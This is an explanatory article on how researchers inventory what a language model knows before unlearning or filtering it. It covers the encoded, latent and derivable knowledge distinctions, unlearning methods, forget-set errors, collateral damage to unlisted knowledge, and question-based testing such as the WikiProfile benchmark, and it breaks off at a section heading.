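# Finding out what a language model knows before removing or restricting that knowledge

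## What it means for a model to know something, and for knowledge to be removed

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn facts from their training text. Some of that knowledge is unwelcome, such as a private person's address, long passages of a copyrighted novel, or technical details that could help someone make a weapon. Developers can keep the relevant text out of the training data or alter the finished model, but either way they need to know what there is to remove. A knowledge inventory is a list or map of what a model knows in a chosen domain, made before developers try to remove anything. Making one is difficult, largely because "knowing" can mean several different things.

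In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use a harmless fact, that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, to show that a wrong answer can have more than one cause. If a user asks where Oasis first played, a model may name the Boardwalk at once. It may also get the answer wrong when it has to reply immediately, but right when it can first generate intermediate reasoning, which developers call thinking. Or it may fail both ways and still recognise the Boardwalk in a list of four venues. In each of these cases the fact is encoded, meaning that the model's parameters store it whether or not the model can produce it on request. An error on an encoded fact is a recall failure.

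A model might also have no record of the gig's venue but have learned, from separate documents, the date of the band's first gig and the club's listings for that date. The fact is then derivable, because the model could work it out from the other two. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper on the field's terminology, gives a shorter example. Anyone who removes "Paris is the capital of France" has to decide what to do about "the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France", from which the model could infer the removed fact. Finally, the fact may be absent, because no training document contained it or because the model did not retain it.

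Calderon and colleagues separated these states using only the models' answers, testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it after seeing the source text up to the point where the answer appears. They count it as known only if the model answers four questions about it, two in the direction of the text (where did Oasis first play?) and two reversed (who first played at the Boardwalk?). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode 95–98% of the facts. They fail to recall between a quarter and a third of them without thinking, and 11–12% with thinking. Reversed questions explain part of the gap. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the direct form and 74% in reverse, but in multiple choice the reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. Wikipedia is a favourable case because developers are likely to give it priority in training,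 and models may well encode obscure or specialised material less completely.

The hardest thing to establish is that a model does not know a fact. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that the completion test can miss facts a model knows, and repeated questioning can miss them too. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers per question from three smaller models. On 9% of the questions, the right answer never appeared, even though a classifier using the model's internal computations ranked it above every wrong one. Knowledge that a model has encoded but that ordinary questions do not bring out is called latent knowledge.

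### Where a model keeps its facts

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the model and adjusts the parameters step by step, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. For example, in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, for instance to turn a text predictor into an assistant.

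As the model processes a text, each layer computes a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token. The model uses the final layer's hidden state to predict the next token. The Oasis fact is spread across many parameters that also serve other purposes, so nobody can check whether it is there or delete it as they could with a row in a database.

### Two routes to removal

Data filtering means leaving documents or tokens out of the training data so that the model never learns from them. O'Brien and colleagues wanted models that lacked certain dual-use knowledge in biology. They used another language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched their whole training corpus for documents containing at least two of those terms. The strict version of their filter removed every match, 8.42% of the pretraining documents, while a less strict version used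 a trained classifier to make the final decision on part of the data. In their EleutherAI blog post, *Deep Ignorance*, the team wrote that they had come to think underfiltering is a more common problem than overfiltering, because removing so much harmless text barely affected most other benchmarks. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. With medicine as their test domain, they reduced the unwanted capability as much as document filtering does, with less damage to the capabilities they wanted to keep.

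Companies also filter pretraining data. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has described using a classifier to remove potentially harmful information, on the grounds that removing it after training is hard. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes detecting, removing and redacting personal data across a pretraining corpus. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI's model card for its open-weights model mentions filtering out hazardous biosecurity knowledge. In the same article, Stella Biderman, a researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, complains that the big laboratories disclose almost nothing about such filtering.

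Unlearning, in the wide sense that much of the literature gives the word, means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge, without training it again from scratch. The developer supplies a forget set, the examples that represent what should go, and usually a retain set, examples that serve to enforce or check the survival of everything else. Three methods recur:

- Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the forget set, adjusting the parameters to make its text less probable. The push never weakens, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that the model soon collapses into gibberish.
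- Negative preference optimization (NPO), their remedy, scales each push by 2*r*^β/(1 + *r*^β), where *r* is the text's current probability divided by its probability under the original model and β is a positive constant. The factor starts at 1, which is plain gradient ascent, and falls towards 0 as the text becomes improbable.
- Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes the hidden states of forget-set text towards a fixed random vector and holds those of retain-set text near their original values, as *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) sets out.

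Filtering and unlearning both require an account of what a model knows or will learn. A filter relies on someone's guess about which documents teach what, and *DETER* (2026) points out that even a refined guess is still a proxy for what the final model will learn from the documents that stay in. A developer planning a filter could at least check what an earlier model trained on similar data knows. Unlearning depends on such an account more directly, because the forget set is itself a list of things to remove. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, warn that a convenient forget set can omit records that contributed to the knowledge. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, note that people who discover that a model can reveal their personal information can name the details they want deleted, but cannot see which of those details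 the model has memorised.

Researchers mostly compare unlearning methods on a few shared benchmarks. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) has 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. A model learns them all by fine-tuning and must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, and scores the result on six criteria, including verbatim copying and how well the model withstands repeated requests to forget. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses four-option multiple-choice questions on material that stands in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

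The benchmarks support different conclusions. TOFU compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the forgotten authors, although Yoon and colleagues note that several later papers use its dataset without this comparison. MUSE makes such a comparison for privacy, but for memorisation it mostly treats lower scores as better. WMDP makes no such comparison because it targets a subject area rather than a specific part of the training data.

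### Five things "removed" can mean

A developer who reports that a model has forgotten where Oasis first played could be making any of these claims, which run roughly from weaker to stronger:

1. The model does not say it in reply to ordinary questions.
2. Prompting does not bring it out, however the question comes.
3. Nobody can read it from the hidden states.
4. The model relearns it no faster than a reference model does, that is, a model trained in the same way but without the target material.
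5. The influence of the training material is gone.

A model that answers "I don't know" does not disclose the information it was asked for. Developers can get this result by fine-tuning the model to refuse, or by filtering its outputs without changing the model's parameters. Yoon and colleagues accept that non-disclosure is often enough when the only concern is what users see, but they object to calling it unlearning. They would reserve that word for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training data.

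The claim about prompting has to hold when testers reword the prompts, use other languages or try jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. It should also hold when the model is allowed to think before answering. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning-trained models had encoded but could not recall directly, so a tester who leaves thinking switched off may count many of those facts as gone. No tester can try every prompt, and Gekhman and colleagues found that a model can know an answer yet never give it in 1,000 samples, so a model could pass a long series of attempts and still have the knowledge.

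Testers therefore train a probe, a small classifier that reads information from the model's hidden states. If a probe can still pick out the Boardwalk as the right venue, the model has presumably kept something. Li and colleagues report that linear probes could not recover what their unlearning method had removed. This is limited evidence of removal, because methods of this type work by scrambling hidden states, and Yoon and colleagues class them as obfuscation for that reason. A successful probe can also mislead. *Forgotten but Recognizable* (2026) examined image classifiers retrained from scratch without any pictures of certain classes, and a linear probe could still recognise those classes from the models' features. The probe did better on more accurate models, presumably because features that separate the remaining classes also help to separate the missing ones. Because these models were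 never trained on the missing classes, they would pass the test of influence, which is supposed to be stronger, but fail the probe test. The ordering of the five claims is therefore only approximate, and a developer needs separate evidence for each.

A recovery test checks whether the knowledge comes back when the model is trained further. Any competent model will learn about the Boardwalk if fine-tuned on the sentence often enough, so the result means little without a reference model for comparison. Unlearned models have often regained lost knowledge after little further training. If a reference model needs far more training to reach the same point, the knowledge was probably still in the unlearned model in some form.

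The claim that the influence is gone has the most exact definition. Imagine deleting the forget set from the training data and training again from scratch. Training involves chance, so this yields a range of possible models, and unlearning succeeds if its own results follow nearly the same distribution. In the version that Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, take over from earlier work, the following must hold for every set *R* of possible models, and must hold again with "unlearned" and "retrained" exchanged:

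Pr[unlearned model in *R*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in *R*] + δ

Small values of ε and δ mean a close match. A model can fail to match by being too ignorant of the removed data, as well as by not being ignorant enough. Lee and colleagues point out that if a model comes to assign a text an abnormally low probability, this can itself reveal that the text was once in the training data.

Suppose the forget set is one article about Oasis and the corpus contains several others that mention the Boardwalk. A model retrained without the article still knows the fact, so under this definition a perfectly unlearned model should know it too. Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling this operation untraining. They would keep "unlearning" for the more ambitious goal of matching a model that never saw any example of the concept, including those missing from the forget set, and they concede that in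 practice it may be impossible to specify them all. Untraining suits a person who wants their records out of a model, but it does little to remove hazardous knowledge if the model can still learn the same thing from documents that stayed in the corpus.

Proving that influence is gone also requires more than the model itself. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, show that different datasets can produce the same trained model yet require very different models once the same examples are deleted. In the Oasis example, only one of two corpora might contain a second page about the gig. If both happened to produce the same model, deleting the first page should leave the fact in place for that corpus and remove it for the other, but a developer could not tell from the parameters which case applied. The standard is hard to meet for large models. *LLM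 Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) uses a coarser three-level scale, from suppression to "true forgetting", and still calls the top level an open challenge.

### Four ways of taking an inventory

Methods for finding out what a model knows fall into four families. The most familiar is asking the model questions and grading the answers. In self-report, the model lists or rates its own knowledge. Probing reads hidden states with a small classifier or projection. Training-data attribution estimates how much each training document contributed to a given behaviour. Questions and self-report work through an ordinary chat interface, but probing needs access to the model's internals, and attribution usually needs the training data as well, which few developers release.

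## What goes wrong when the list of things to remove is wrong

A list of things to remove can leave out something the model knows, or include something it never learned. Both errors are hard to study in a commercial model because outsiders don't know exactly what it was trained on. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing what their model would know.

They took 20 of the 200 invented authors in the TOFU benchmark as the people who want their information deleted. For each author they chose 15 question-answer pairs and split them equally:

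- Requested facts, which the model learns and the forget set includes.
- Omitted facts, which the model learns but the forget set leaves out.
- Never-learned facts, which the forget set includes although the model has never seen them.

The researchers then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on the ten learned facts per author and on everything about the other 180 authors.

Kim and colleagues ran gradient ascent twice, once on the requested facts alone and once on the requested and never-learned facts together. The table gives the average probability the model assigned to the correct answers. Questions about real authors separately test the model's general knowledge.

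| Forget set | Step | Requested facts | Omitted facts | Other invented authors | Real authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.058 |
| Requested only | 12 | 0.921 | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.077 |
| Requested only | 24 | 0.650 | 0.901 | 0.888 | 0.081 |
| Requested only | 36 | 0.442 | 0.740 | 0.749 | 0.070 |
| Requested only | 60 | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.658 | 0.063 |
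| Requested and never-learned | 12 | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.981 | 0.030 |
| Requested and never-learned | 24 | 0.623 | 0.734 | 0.744 | 0.010 |
| Requested and never-learned | 36 | 0.410 | 0.485 | 0.485 | 0.006 |
| Requested and never-learned | 60 | 0.292 | 0.382 | 0.412 | 0.004 |

In the first run, the model's knowledge of the omitted facts weakened, but hardly faster than its knowledge of unrelated authors, even though the omitted facts concerned the same people as the requested ones. If someone's request listed only half of what the model knew about them, the model would retain the other half about as well as facts about unrelated people.

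Adding never-learned facts to the list barely improved the intended forgetting. After 60 steps, the score for the requested facts was 0.292, compared with 0.312 in the first run, while the score for the other invented authors was 0.412, compared with 0.658. The probability of correct answers about real authors fell from 0.058 to 0.004, whereas it had barely changed in the first run. The model could still answer many of those questions, and the overlap between its answers and the correct ones fell only from 0.886 to 0.750.

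### Why forgetting one fact changes others

A short calculation explains most of this. Write θ for the model's parameters and L_D(θ) for its loss on a set of facts D, which is higher when the correct answers are less probable. The gradient g_D is a list of numbers, one per parameter, giving the direction in which that loss rises fastest. Gradient ascent on a forget set F moves the parameters a small distance along the gradient for F, with η as the step size:

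θ′ = θ + η·g_F

For a small move, the change in the loss on any other set D is approximately the inner product of the move and the gradient for D. (To take an inner product, multiply the matching entries of two lists and add up the results.) Since the move is η·g_F, this gives

change in L_D ≈ η·⟨g_F, g_D⟩

Suppose a model had only two parameters and the step size were 0.1. Let the gradient be (3, 1) for the requested facts, (0.5, 0.5) for the omitted facts and (0, 2) for the other authors. One step on the requested facts then has these effects:

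- The loss on the requested facts rises by 0.1 × (3×3 + 1×1) = 1.0.
- The loss on the omitted facts rises by 0.1 × (3×0.5 + 1×0.5) = 0.2.
- The loss on the other authors rises by 0.1 × (3×0 + 1×2) = 0.2.

Loss on the omitted facts rises exactly as much as loss on everything else, so the step has not targeted them. Kim and colleagues measure targeting by taking the loss change for a set of facts and subtracting the loss change for the other authors. In the example, that leaves 0.8 for the requested facts and 0 for the omitted ones. In their real model, the figure for the requested facts rose steeply during unlearning, while the figure for the omitted facts stayed near zero.

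Adding an equal number of never-learned facts with a gradient of (1, 4) changes the forget set's gradient to the average of (3, 1) and (1, 4), which is (2, 2.5). The loss on the requested facts now rises by only 0.85, and the loss on the other authors rises by 0.5, two and a half times as much as before. The never-learned facts caused most of the damage in the real model too. Kim and colleagues argue that this happens because a gradient for something the model has not memorised has no specific target, so it overlaps broadly with the gradients for everything else. The gradient's size probably matters too, because a model that already gives an answer a probability of 0.995 has a loss close to zero and usually a small gradient, whereas an unfamiliar answer can produce a large one.

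The formula describes a single small step and cannot predict a whole run, but the pattern held when Kim and colleagues tried larger forget sets. They compared three ways of writing a forget set without access to the training data. When a language model wrote the list by recalling facts about the authors, 91% of the items matched nothing the target model had been taught, and unlearning them raised the loss on other authors by 3.53 from a baseline of 0.45. A list in the style of an existing benchmark had 68% unmatched items and raised the loss by 0.31. Their own method, CONFS, which builds the list from the target model's answers, had 54% and raised the loss by 0.11. These percentages are probably too high, because the matching rule can reject an item that covers only part of a fact. Forgetting did not spread to facts left out of the list in any of the three cases.

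### When omitted facts go too

Other experiments suggest that omitted facts do not always survive. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a random 5% of the forget set on the WMDP and MUSE benchmarks and unlearned about as much as with all of it, provided they trained for longer. They attribute this to a small number of keywords that account for most of the unlearning. A few articles on one of WMDP's subjects will share much of its vocabulary, whereas a person's birthplace and their father's profession have no such vocabulary in common. An incomplete list may therefore matter less for removing a subject than for removing someone's private details. Pal and colleagues also found that models unlearned with the small subsets might be easier to retrain on the lost material.

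How the training text presented the facts also matters. Kim and colleagues' model learned each fact from its own question-answer pair, but a real biography mixes many facts together. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on paragraphs that each covered everything about one invented person, then tried to unlearn individual facts. They scored the result on a scale where 0.5 means that targeted facts and facts meant to be kept fade at the same rate. Gradient ascent was barely selective, scoring between 0.45 and 0.54. The scores rose to between 0.57 and 0.61 when the paragraphs were plain strings of separate sentences. Under these conditions, unlearning might well remove a fact that was left off the list, but it would also remove facts that the developer wanted to keep.

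A list can also name the right facts in too few forms. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes a test case on the 1986 Challenger disaster, which its three-billion-parameter model knew about from pretraining. After NPO training on questions from an older dataset, the model revealed 16% of the target facts when asked directly, down from 92%. It still revealed 92% when asked reversed questions, which supply the fact and ask for the event. Training on the paper's own dataset, which includes reversed questions, lowered these figures to 8% for direct questions and 0% for reversed ones. The better data improved every method tested except RMU, after which reversed questions still revealed 96% of the facts.

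### Damage to knowledge that nobody listed

Unlearning harms other knowledge even when every item on the list is correct. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also weakens "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly, based on a comparison of the directions of the two parameter updates. The updates are so similar because most of what the model computes for either sentence is not specific to France or Spain.

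Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, measured how far such damage spreads. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and built 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They then ran three unlearning methods on two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, and recorded the change in perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder for the model to predict. With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose to 5.20 times its original value on the forget set, 3.80 times on other passages about the same topic and 2.42 times on unrelated topics. The order was the same for all six combinations of model and method.

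Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so these ratios correspond to loss increases of about 1.65, 1.34 and 0.88. Loss on unrelated topics therefore rose roughly half as much as loss on the target. The gentler methods, NPO and UNDIAL, did far less harm, but they raised perplexity on the forget set to only 1.05–1.65 times its original value, which may not be enough to count as forgetting.

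Large perplexity ratios can also overstate the loss of usable knowledge. Su and colleagues gave the gradient-ascent Llama models multiple-choice questions written from the same passages. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set, 3.6 on the rest of the topic and 2.9 on other topics. The models still answered 52.1% of the forget-set questions correctly, down from 61.4% before unlearning, so they had lost some unrelated knowledge without losing most of what they were supposed to forget.

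Some forget sets did much more harm than others, and Su and colleagues tried to predict which. They trained simple statistical models on 80 features of the texts, such as passage length and how similar the forget set was to the text at risk. The most predictive feature was the distance between the two sets of text in an embedding space, where passages with similar meanings lie close together. The best statistical model for each combination of language model and unlearning method explained between 58% and 89% of the variation in damage on a topic absent from its training data. A developer could use such a tool to reject a risky forget set early, but would first have to run many unlearning trials to train it.

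There is also a theoretical reason to expect damage close to the target. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) analysed gradient ascent on a single data point in linear regression, one of the simplest kinds of model. They found that the average extra error on another point, compared with retraining from scratch, grows with the square of the inner product between that point and the deleted one. They saw a similar pattern in image classifiers. After they removed the digit 9, the digits that the classifier represented most like a 9 lost the most accuracy.

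Because the damage is uneven, a broad exam can miss it. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) defines a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though the answer is not in the forget set. The researchers used a language model to write adjacent questions, which are harmless questions around keywords from the forget set. To find latent questions, they trained a question-writing model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the unlearned model replied badly. Another language model graded the replies from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant gibberish or an unfinished answer. Before unlearning, at most 1% of the replies in any group received a 1. MMLU, in the last column, is a standard multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

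| Unlearning method | Adjacent questions graded 1 | Latent questions graded 1 | MMLU accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for changing retained text | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5%, 51.6% |
| Gradient ascent with random replies and training on retained text | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5%, 51.2% |
| NPO with training on retained text | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5%, 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5%, 57.4% |

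The failure rate near 100% on the latent questions is almost built in, because Ko and colleagues kept only questions that had already earned the highest reward during the search. It shows that such questions exist and that a search can find them, but not how often a user would meet one. The adjacent questions are better evidence of ordinary damage, because Ko and colleagues wrote them without reference to any particular unlearned model. The RMU model, for instance, could not give a coherent answer about how virology relates to other sciences. Part of the contrast with MMLU may come from the format, since picking one of four options is easier than writing a paragraph.

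Repairing the holes was difficult. Ko and colleagues fine-tuned one unlearned model on the questions they had found, which raised its average grade on adjacent questions from 3.5 to 7.5. But the share of harmful replies to harmful prompts rose from zero to 10%, and with a different training objective it was 90%. They also tried three rounds of adding the holes to the retain set and repeating the unlearning. Harmful replies stayed at zero, but each new search found latent questions, 87–95% of which received the lowest grade. This may be because further training on retained examples can restore performance on those examples without restoring it on others nearby, as Dolgova and Stich's analysis of another method, which trains on random labels, suggests.

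Choosing retain examples close to the target seems to help. Peleg and colleagues asked questions about the Challenger shuttle but not the disaster, and the original model answered 44% of them correctly. After unlearning with the older dataset, accuracy fell to between 0% and 16%, depending on the method. When the retain set included closely related examples like these, a method that combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on retained facts averaged 45.2% accuracy across all the retain questions. The same method averaged 23.8% with the older dataset, and the model averaged 51.1% before unlearning. To write such a retain set, a developer has to know what the model knows about closely related topics as well as the target.

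### What small models and invented facts leave open

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned their model on the invented facts shortly before removing them, which may make forgetting look easier than it is. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, compared real and invented faces and landmarks in two models that handle both images and text. Knowledge added by fine-tuning collapsed within the first pass of unlearning, while knowledge from pretraining faded much more slowly. They also point out that a developer can always undo fine-tuning without losing other knowledge by going back to the earlier model. No earlier model exists for pretrained knowledge, and under their assumptions removing it means losing some other knowledge too. Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, in *Anatomy of Unlearning*, used a benchmark of 28,600 real facts and also found that pretrained and fine-tuned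 models respond differently to unlearning.

Real facts also vary in how often they occur in training data. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, showed that frequent facts are harder to unlearn, both in small models trained on invented biographies and in OLMo-7B, whose training data is public. Among the small models, with 20 million to 210 million parameters, the larger ones were better at completing a biography correctly after they had stopped answering questions about it. If this trend continues beyond those sizes, a larger model could appear to have forgotten the facts it was meant to unlearn while keeping more of them.

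The language models in these experiments have at most about eight billion parameters. A larger model might store facts more separately, which would reduce the overlap between gradients and the damage to unrelated knowledge, but these experiments cannot show whether it does. Gradient ascent alone is also an unusually blunt method. With the free-recall list, the probability of correct answers about other authors ended at 0.759 when Kim and colleagues added training on retained facts, compared with 0.527 when they did not. They did not repeat their three-way split with facts about real people from pretraining, which would have required knowing which of those facts the model had learned.

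## Testing knowledge with questions

Kim and colleagues knew what their model had learned because they had taught it, but a developer with an ordinary pretrained model usually has to test it with questions. A question bank is a set of questions with reference answers, and the simplest knowledge score is the share that the model answers correctly. For an inventory, the individual results matter more than the total because they determine which facts go on the list. The inventory will omit facts the model knows if the test is too hard, and include facts it never learned if the test is too easy.

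### From an answer to a score

When a model answers in its own words, researchers usually use a second language model to grade the answers. Some answers are hard to grade, such as "1776" when the reference answer is 4 July 1776. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) compared one such grader's verdicts on 200 answers with labels that an author had checked, and the two agreed on 93%. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the grader had rejected a correct answer, five times because the answer gave only the year of a date. Free answers therefore undercount knowledge slightly. Refusals can make the undercount much larger, because a model trained to decline questions about pathogens may know many of the answers.

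A model can also fail to give a fact it knows because of how the question is worded. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tested BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, and looked at the probability it gave each possible answer. One of the facts tested was that Microsoft developed the DirectX software. The table shows log probabilities, where values closer to zero mean a more likely answer.

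| Prompt | Microsoft | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| DirectX is developed by ___ | −2.21 | −1.06 |
| ___ released the DirectX | −1.77 | below −3.19 |
| DirectX is created by ___ | −2.23 | −2.30 |
| Average | −2.07 | below −2.18 |

A tester who used only the first prompt would conclude that BERT did not know the answer. Across 41 types of fact, BERT's accuracy was 31.1% with one handwritten prompt per type, 34.1% with the best single prompt from an automatic search, and 39.6% with a combination of prompts. A single prompt gives only a lower bound on what a model knows, but the scores also include some guesses. Always choosing the most common answer for each type of fact would score 22%, partly because more than half of the answers about people's native language were French.

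Scoring the likelihood of possible answers can reveal one that the model ranks second and would never give. However, the tester needs access to the model's probabilities and, for longer answers, usually has to supply the candidates.

A model's answer can also change from one attempt to the next, because it picks tokens partly at random. Testers who sample several answers need a rule for combining them. Under a majority rule, a fact counts as known only if the model produces it reliably. Under a more generous rule, pass@*k*, the model passes if any of *k* answers is right. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of passing is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that guesses correctly one time in twenty would pass 56% of the time with 16 attempts. Pass@*k* suits a search for leftover knowledge, but it also counts lucky guesses as knowledge, especially where few answers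 are plausible. Even pass@*k* can miss latent knowledge, as Gekhman and colleagues found.

### Guessing and shortcuts in multiple choice

Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade and give credit for facts that a model can recognise but not produce. They also reward guessing. If a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers and picks at random among four options for the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 70% would mean that it knows 60% of the answers.

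This correction assumes that models guess at random, but they often do better. O'Brien and colleagues gave three models the answer options from WMDP's biology questions without the questions themselves. For 405 of the 1,273 questions (31.8%), all three models picked the right option, whereas independent random guessing would produce about 20 such cases. One of the models was Llama 3.3, whose training data ends before the benchmark's release, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. The researchers kept the other 868 questions as a more robust test.

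Carelessly written options can let a model answer a multiple-choice question without seeing the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) describes a case in which one option differed in kind from the rest. Once the options were all of the same kind, the model could no longer answer from the options alone. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that even DeBERTa, a small and fairly old text classifier, can learn to pick right answers this way on some benchmarks.

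A question that models can answer from the options alone is not always flawed, though. *Test-Time Reasoners* also found cases in which the models' written reasoning showed a legitimate way to reach the answer. For instance, a model might notice that only one of four statements is true, which takes knowledge of the subject. Dropping every question that models can answer this way may therefore remove some that test facts they know.

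Adding options makes guessing harder. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, gave seven models the same questions with 4, 8, 16 and 32 options, and accuracy fell as the number of options rose. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) merges the options of several questions into one longer list. On the same questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, this lowered Gemma 4 26B's accuracy from 72.5% to 51.8%, but the stronger Gemini 3.8 Flash fell only from 89.8% to 88.6%. The drops were closer in size on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where the two models lost 13.5 and 7.5 percentage points respectively. Because the size of the drop depends on both the model and the subject, a developer can't correct for guessing by subtracting the same amount from every score.

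### WikiProfile: separating storage from recall

Calderon and colleagues call their benchmark WikiProfile. Each of its 2,150 facts comes with ten tasks, and the results together classify the fact.

An automated pipeline run by Gemini 2.5 Pro searched 10,000 Wikipedia pages for names, dates and other details that the preceding text determined but did not give away. It found 12,031 candidates that passed its checks, and the researchers took a balanced sample of 5,000. The pipeline then wrote questions about each fact, searched the web for rival answers, and discarded any fact with a question that failed, which left about 2,200. The researchers reviewed 237 facts that had at least one question all four of their strongest models got wrong, and removed 43.

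The model gives eight answers to each question. A grader marks them, and the question's grade is

*g*(*q*) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

Answers that are only partly right, or that don't attempt the question, count as neither right nor wrong. The model passes a question if its grade on that question is above 0.5.

The test for encoding has two tasks. In one, the model continues the source text from just before the answer. In the other, it reads the same text and answers a question about the missing detail. Passing either is enough:

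encoded: *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for **some** encoding task *q*

Calderon and colleagues reason that if a model reproduces a fact in any such context, it must have stored that fact. They switch thinking off for this test so that the model has less chance to work out the answer from other facts.

The test for knowing removes the source text. The model must pass a direct question, a reversed question and a more natural rewording of each:

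known: *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for **every** knowledge question *q*

The researchers run this test with and without thinking, which gives five profiles.

| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

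In fewer than 0.5% of cases, the model knows a fact without thinking but fails the encoding test, so the case fits none of these profiles. Calderon and colleagues attribute these cases to sampling noise or grading errors.

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The direct questions ask for the bassist, and the reversed ones ask for the band. The following model results are invented for illustration.

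| Task | Correct without thinking | Correct with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the source text | 3 of 8 | Not tested |
| Answer a question after the source text | 5 of 7 | Not tested |
| Direct question | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Direct question, reworded | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Reversed question | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Reversed question, reworded | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

In the second row, one answer was only partly right and does not count. The grade is 5/7, or 0.71, so the fact is encoded even though the model failed to continue the text. Without thinking, the model fails both reversed questions, so it does not know the fact. With thinking, it passes all four questions, so the profile is recall with thinking. One more wrong answer in the last row would lower that row's grade to exactly 0.5, which is not a pass, and the profile would change to recall failure.

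### What the 13 models could recall

Calderon and colleagues collected about 4.5 million answers from the 13 models. The strongest models encode nearly all the facts but fail to recall 25–33% of them without thinking. Thinking recovers 40–65% of the encoded facts that reasoning-trained models can't recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts that aren't encoded. This suggests that thinking mainly helps models retrieve what they have stored.

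Larger models stored more facts but did not become equally good at recalling them. Among the Gemma 3 models, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Recall failures rose over the same range, to as much as 40% when the models answered without thinking.

Obscure facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the obscure pages. Thinking raised recall by 11.3 percentage points for the popular facts and 20.1 for the obscure ones. The private details and specialised facts that developers want to remove are likely to be obscure, so an inventory based on direct questions that the model answers without thinking could miss a large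 share of them.

The gap between encoding and recall depends partly on how they are defined. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would pass at least one of two encoding tasks 99% of the time, but all four knowledge questions only 66% of the time. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so the effect is probably smaller, but some of the 25–33% may come from requiring four passes instead of one. The differences between obscure and popular facts are harder to explain this way, because both groups face the same tests.

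Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing questions worded close to the source text with more natural versions, and found no significant effect of rewording in any of them. BERT's sensitivity to wording may be mostly a weakness of older models. However, the tests compared overall distributions, so a model could still answer a question about a particular fact correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another.

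### Asking in the other direction

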